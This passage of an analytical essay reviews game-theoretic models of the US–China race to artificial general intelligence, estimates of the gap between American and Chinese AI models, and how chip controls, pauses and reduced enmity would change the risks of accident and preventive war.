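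Stafford's model and the one from 2013 give different results for parity because their assumptions about laggards differ. In the earlier model, a team that is behind has no chance once the leader chooses its safety level, so a large gap ends the competition. In Stafford's model, a state can succeed while it is behind, and catching up gives it a safer way to compete. Real races probably have some of both features. Neither model includes a choice about research spending, although governments facing a widening gap might respond first by spending more.

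### What rivals do when they learn their positions

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. Teams that learn they are close in capability start to cut corners on safety.

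According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), this result depends on how much luck affects the race. In the paper's model, the better performer is more likely, but not certain, to win. A race is *decisive* if a small lead in performance greatly changes the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 might win 55% of the time in a race with low decisiveness and 98% of the time in a very decisive one.

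When rivals learn each other's capabilities, those far apart compete less and those close together compete more. In Emery-Xu and co-authors' example, where enmity is 0.9, this knowledge makes a disaster more likely only if a lead of 0.2 wins more than about 77% of the time. If such a lead wins less often, the knowledge makes a disaster less likely. On accident risk, Kreps's argument for a more transparent AGI race is therefore stronger if nobody knows which research path will succeed than if progress comes mainly from adding computing power. When computing power drives progress, the state with more chips can be fairly sure of winning.

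The race becomes more dangerous when the model allows the loser's AI, and not only the winner's, to cause a disaster. Losers tend to be less careful, and each state has some incentive to rely on the other's precautions.

### Two recent models of the choice to race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose whether to accelerate their work on AGI at the expense of safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. A country that keeps to its normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one-half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger from a rushed AGI.

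A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and pays c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, so that the gain is 2.4:

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7.4 for the faster country, 2.6 for the other | 4.4 for the faster country, −0.4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 2 each |

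If the cost is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 6. If the cost is 4, neither wants to accelerate first, but each will if it expects the other to. The countries then need a way to reassure each other, and Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

The result depends on the assumption that one country's haste is enough to create all of the danger, so a country facing a racing rival makes nobody safer by holding back. If a second racer added to the danger, holding back might make sense even when the rival races.

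In a version of the model with many rounds, the countries also earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. With a cost of 1 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, they can sustain restraint if each earns at least 0.16 more per round at the normal pace than by accelerating alone. With a 50% chance of AGI, the difference has to be at least 1.4, so cooperation is harder when AGI seems close. But the two countries are identical in both versions, so the model can't show how a lead would affect their choices.

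*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, with the size of the lead as a parameter. In the model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of experts. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 minus the *winner's advantage*. If the winner loses control, both states lose C. The model also includes uncertainty about the technology, which makes the better-placed state less certain to win.

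The next table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. The percentages in the headings are the leader's chances of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal states (50%) | Moderate lead (73%) | Large lead (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
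| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause | Both pause |

Where the table gives two outcomes, both states would prefer the pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. A bigger lead makes a pause more likely when the states greatly fear a disaster. The leader is then willing to pause whatever its rival does, and the laggard prefers to follow. When they fear a disaster only moderately, a laggard that is far behind has little to gain from a joint pause, because it would have a 12% chance of winning if both paused, compared with 38% if it raced alone.

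Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, which follows from their model. They also conclude that growing concern about AI makes a moratorium more plausible, but they base this largely on open letters, polls and summits, which are weak evidence of how governments would weigh a disaster against losing to a rival. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

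A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, and one of the two states always does, so pausing is closer to very careful development than to a complete halt. During a real moratorium, neither state would win, and the laggard might use the time to catch up.

### How large the gap is now

Most current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best closed ones are American. The researcher Sebastian Raschka finds when a public closed model first matched an open model's score on a fixed set of benchmarks. According to the Japanese HeadTopics article *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the best open model on 3 December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, which puts the gap at about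 three months.

Other measures give different answers:

- Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026.
- Soon afterwards, US government testers put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.
- *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers may tune their models to tests they can see.

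AI model rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

These figures show how well a single model does on set tasks, mostly in areas such as coding and mathematics, and don't measure military power. In July, the British and American government institutes ran a test more relevant to military power, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in a web browser's software and measured how far each model could get towards a working attack. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 76% and gained full control in 20 cases. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi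 K3 averaged 32% and never gained full control. This gap looks much wider than the one on general benchmarks, but the test covers only one kind of hacking.

A state's power also depends on how many copies of a model it can run. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%. Even if their models were equally good, the United States could run about five times as many copies. Models with the same benchmark score could also bring the two countries' armed forces different benefits. Private companies own the best American models, and one of them, Anthropic, has clashed with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while China has a policy of passing civilian technology to its armed forces.

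A lead of a few months could also become much more important if AI began to speed up its own development, because the same delay leaves a rival further behind in ability when progress is faster. The software organization Mozilla estimated in September that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they could complete, and that closed models doubled that length every 5.5 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At that pace, closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the length doubled every month, a 4.4-month lead would let closed models complete tasks 21 times as long.

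### Policies that change the gap

Since 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Korea Times reports that China has still gained ground. One reason may be *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. A state short of chips can reproduce some of a rival's abilities this way, but it can't run as many copies of the resulting model. Chip controls may therefore do more to preserve an American advantage in the use of AI than in the quality of the best model.

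In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.5, controls that increase a leader's advantage from 0.1 to 0.3 reduce the risk of disaster from 80% to 40%. Suppose the wider lead will also reduce the laggard's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.3. With the costs and patience in the earlier example of preventive war, the laggard would fight to avoid any drop above about 0.08, so the controls would make an accident less likely but an attack more likely. If the laggard were as hostile as the one that gambles in Stafford's model, and still had a chance of winning, the risks of accident and attack could both rise.

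Narrowing the gap can have the opposite effects. If a third country sold the laggard enough chips to catch up, the risk of disaster in Stafford's model would fall from 41% to 7% at an enmity of 0.9. But if the leader expected its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.6 to 0.5, the drop would be almost twice the loss that provokes an attack in the preventive-war example. A leader that sold the chips itself would have less reason to attack, since it could stop selling them. At an enmity of 0.15, nobody would gain from narrowing the gap, because the risk of an accident would also double.

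Proposals to slow AI development range from a six-month pause, which an open letter called for in 2023, to the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wants. The effect of slowing down depends heavily on whether both states do it. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader with an 88% chance of winning when both race can cut the risk of disaster from 15% to about 6% by pausing alone, but its chance of winning then falls to 62%. A leader that feared the consequences of pausing alone might sabotage its rival's data centres to give itself time to be careful. If both states slowed down, accidents would become less likely and power would shift more gradually. That should reduce the pressure for preventive war, although a slow shift can still cause one if it lasts long enough.

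A joint slowdown would preserve much of the lead, so the laggard has more reason to refuse or cheat. With the large lead in the table, the leader would join a pause even if losing control did no harm beyond the lost victory, while the laggard would join only if the harm were above about 3.6. The leader might have to offer something in return, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits, and both would need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

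Political debate in Washington often treats the size of the AI gap as the only thing that matters. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the White House AI adviser David Sacks responded to Kimi K3 by arguing that the United States must not slow its AI development with excessive regulation. In the race models, a narrowing gap is a reason for haste only if losing is bad enough to justify a greater risk of disaster. Another common response is that America should sell China more computing power because Chinese models are already good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Kimi K3* that this would only help China run those models and build better ones. That is probably true, but whether it would make an accident more likely depends on how hostile the two states are and how large the gap in AI is now.

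Reducing enmity would help whatever the size of the gap. In the models of Armstrong, Stafford and Emery-Xu, it lowers the risk of an accident, or at least doesn't raise it, because a state that can tolerate its rival's success has less reason to take risks. It also makes preventive war less likely, since a declining state that expects fair treatment has less reason to attack. Stafford and his co-authors therefore suggest that other countries consider building trust between the rivals before trying to widen or narrow the gap.
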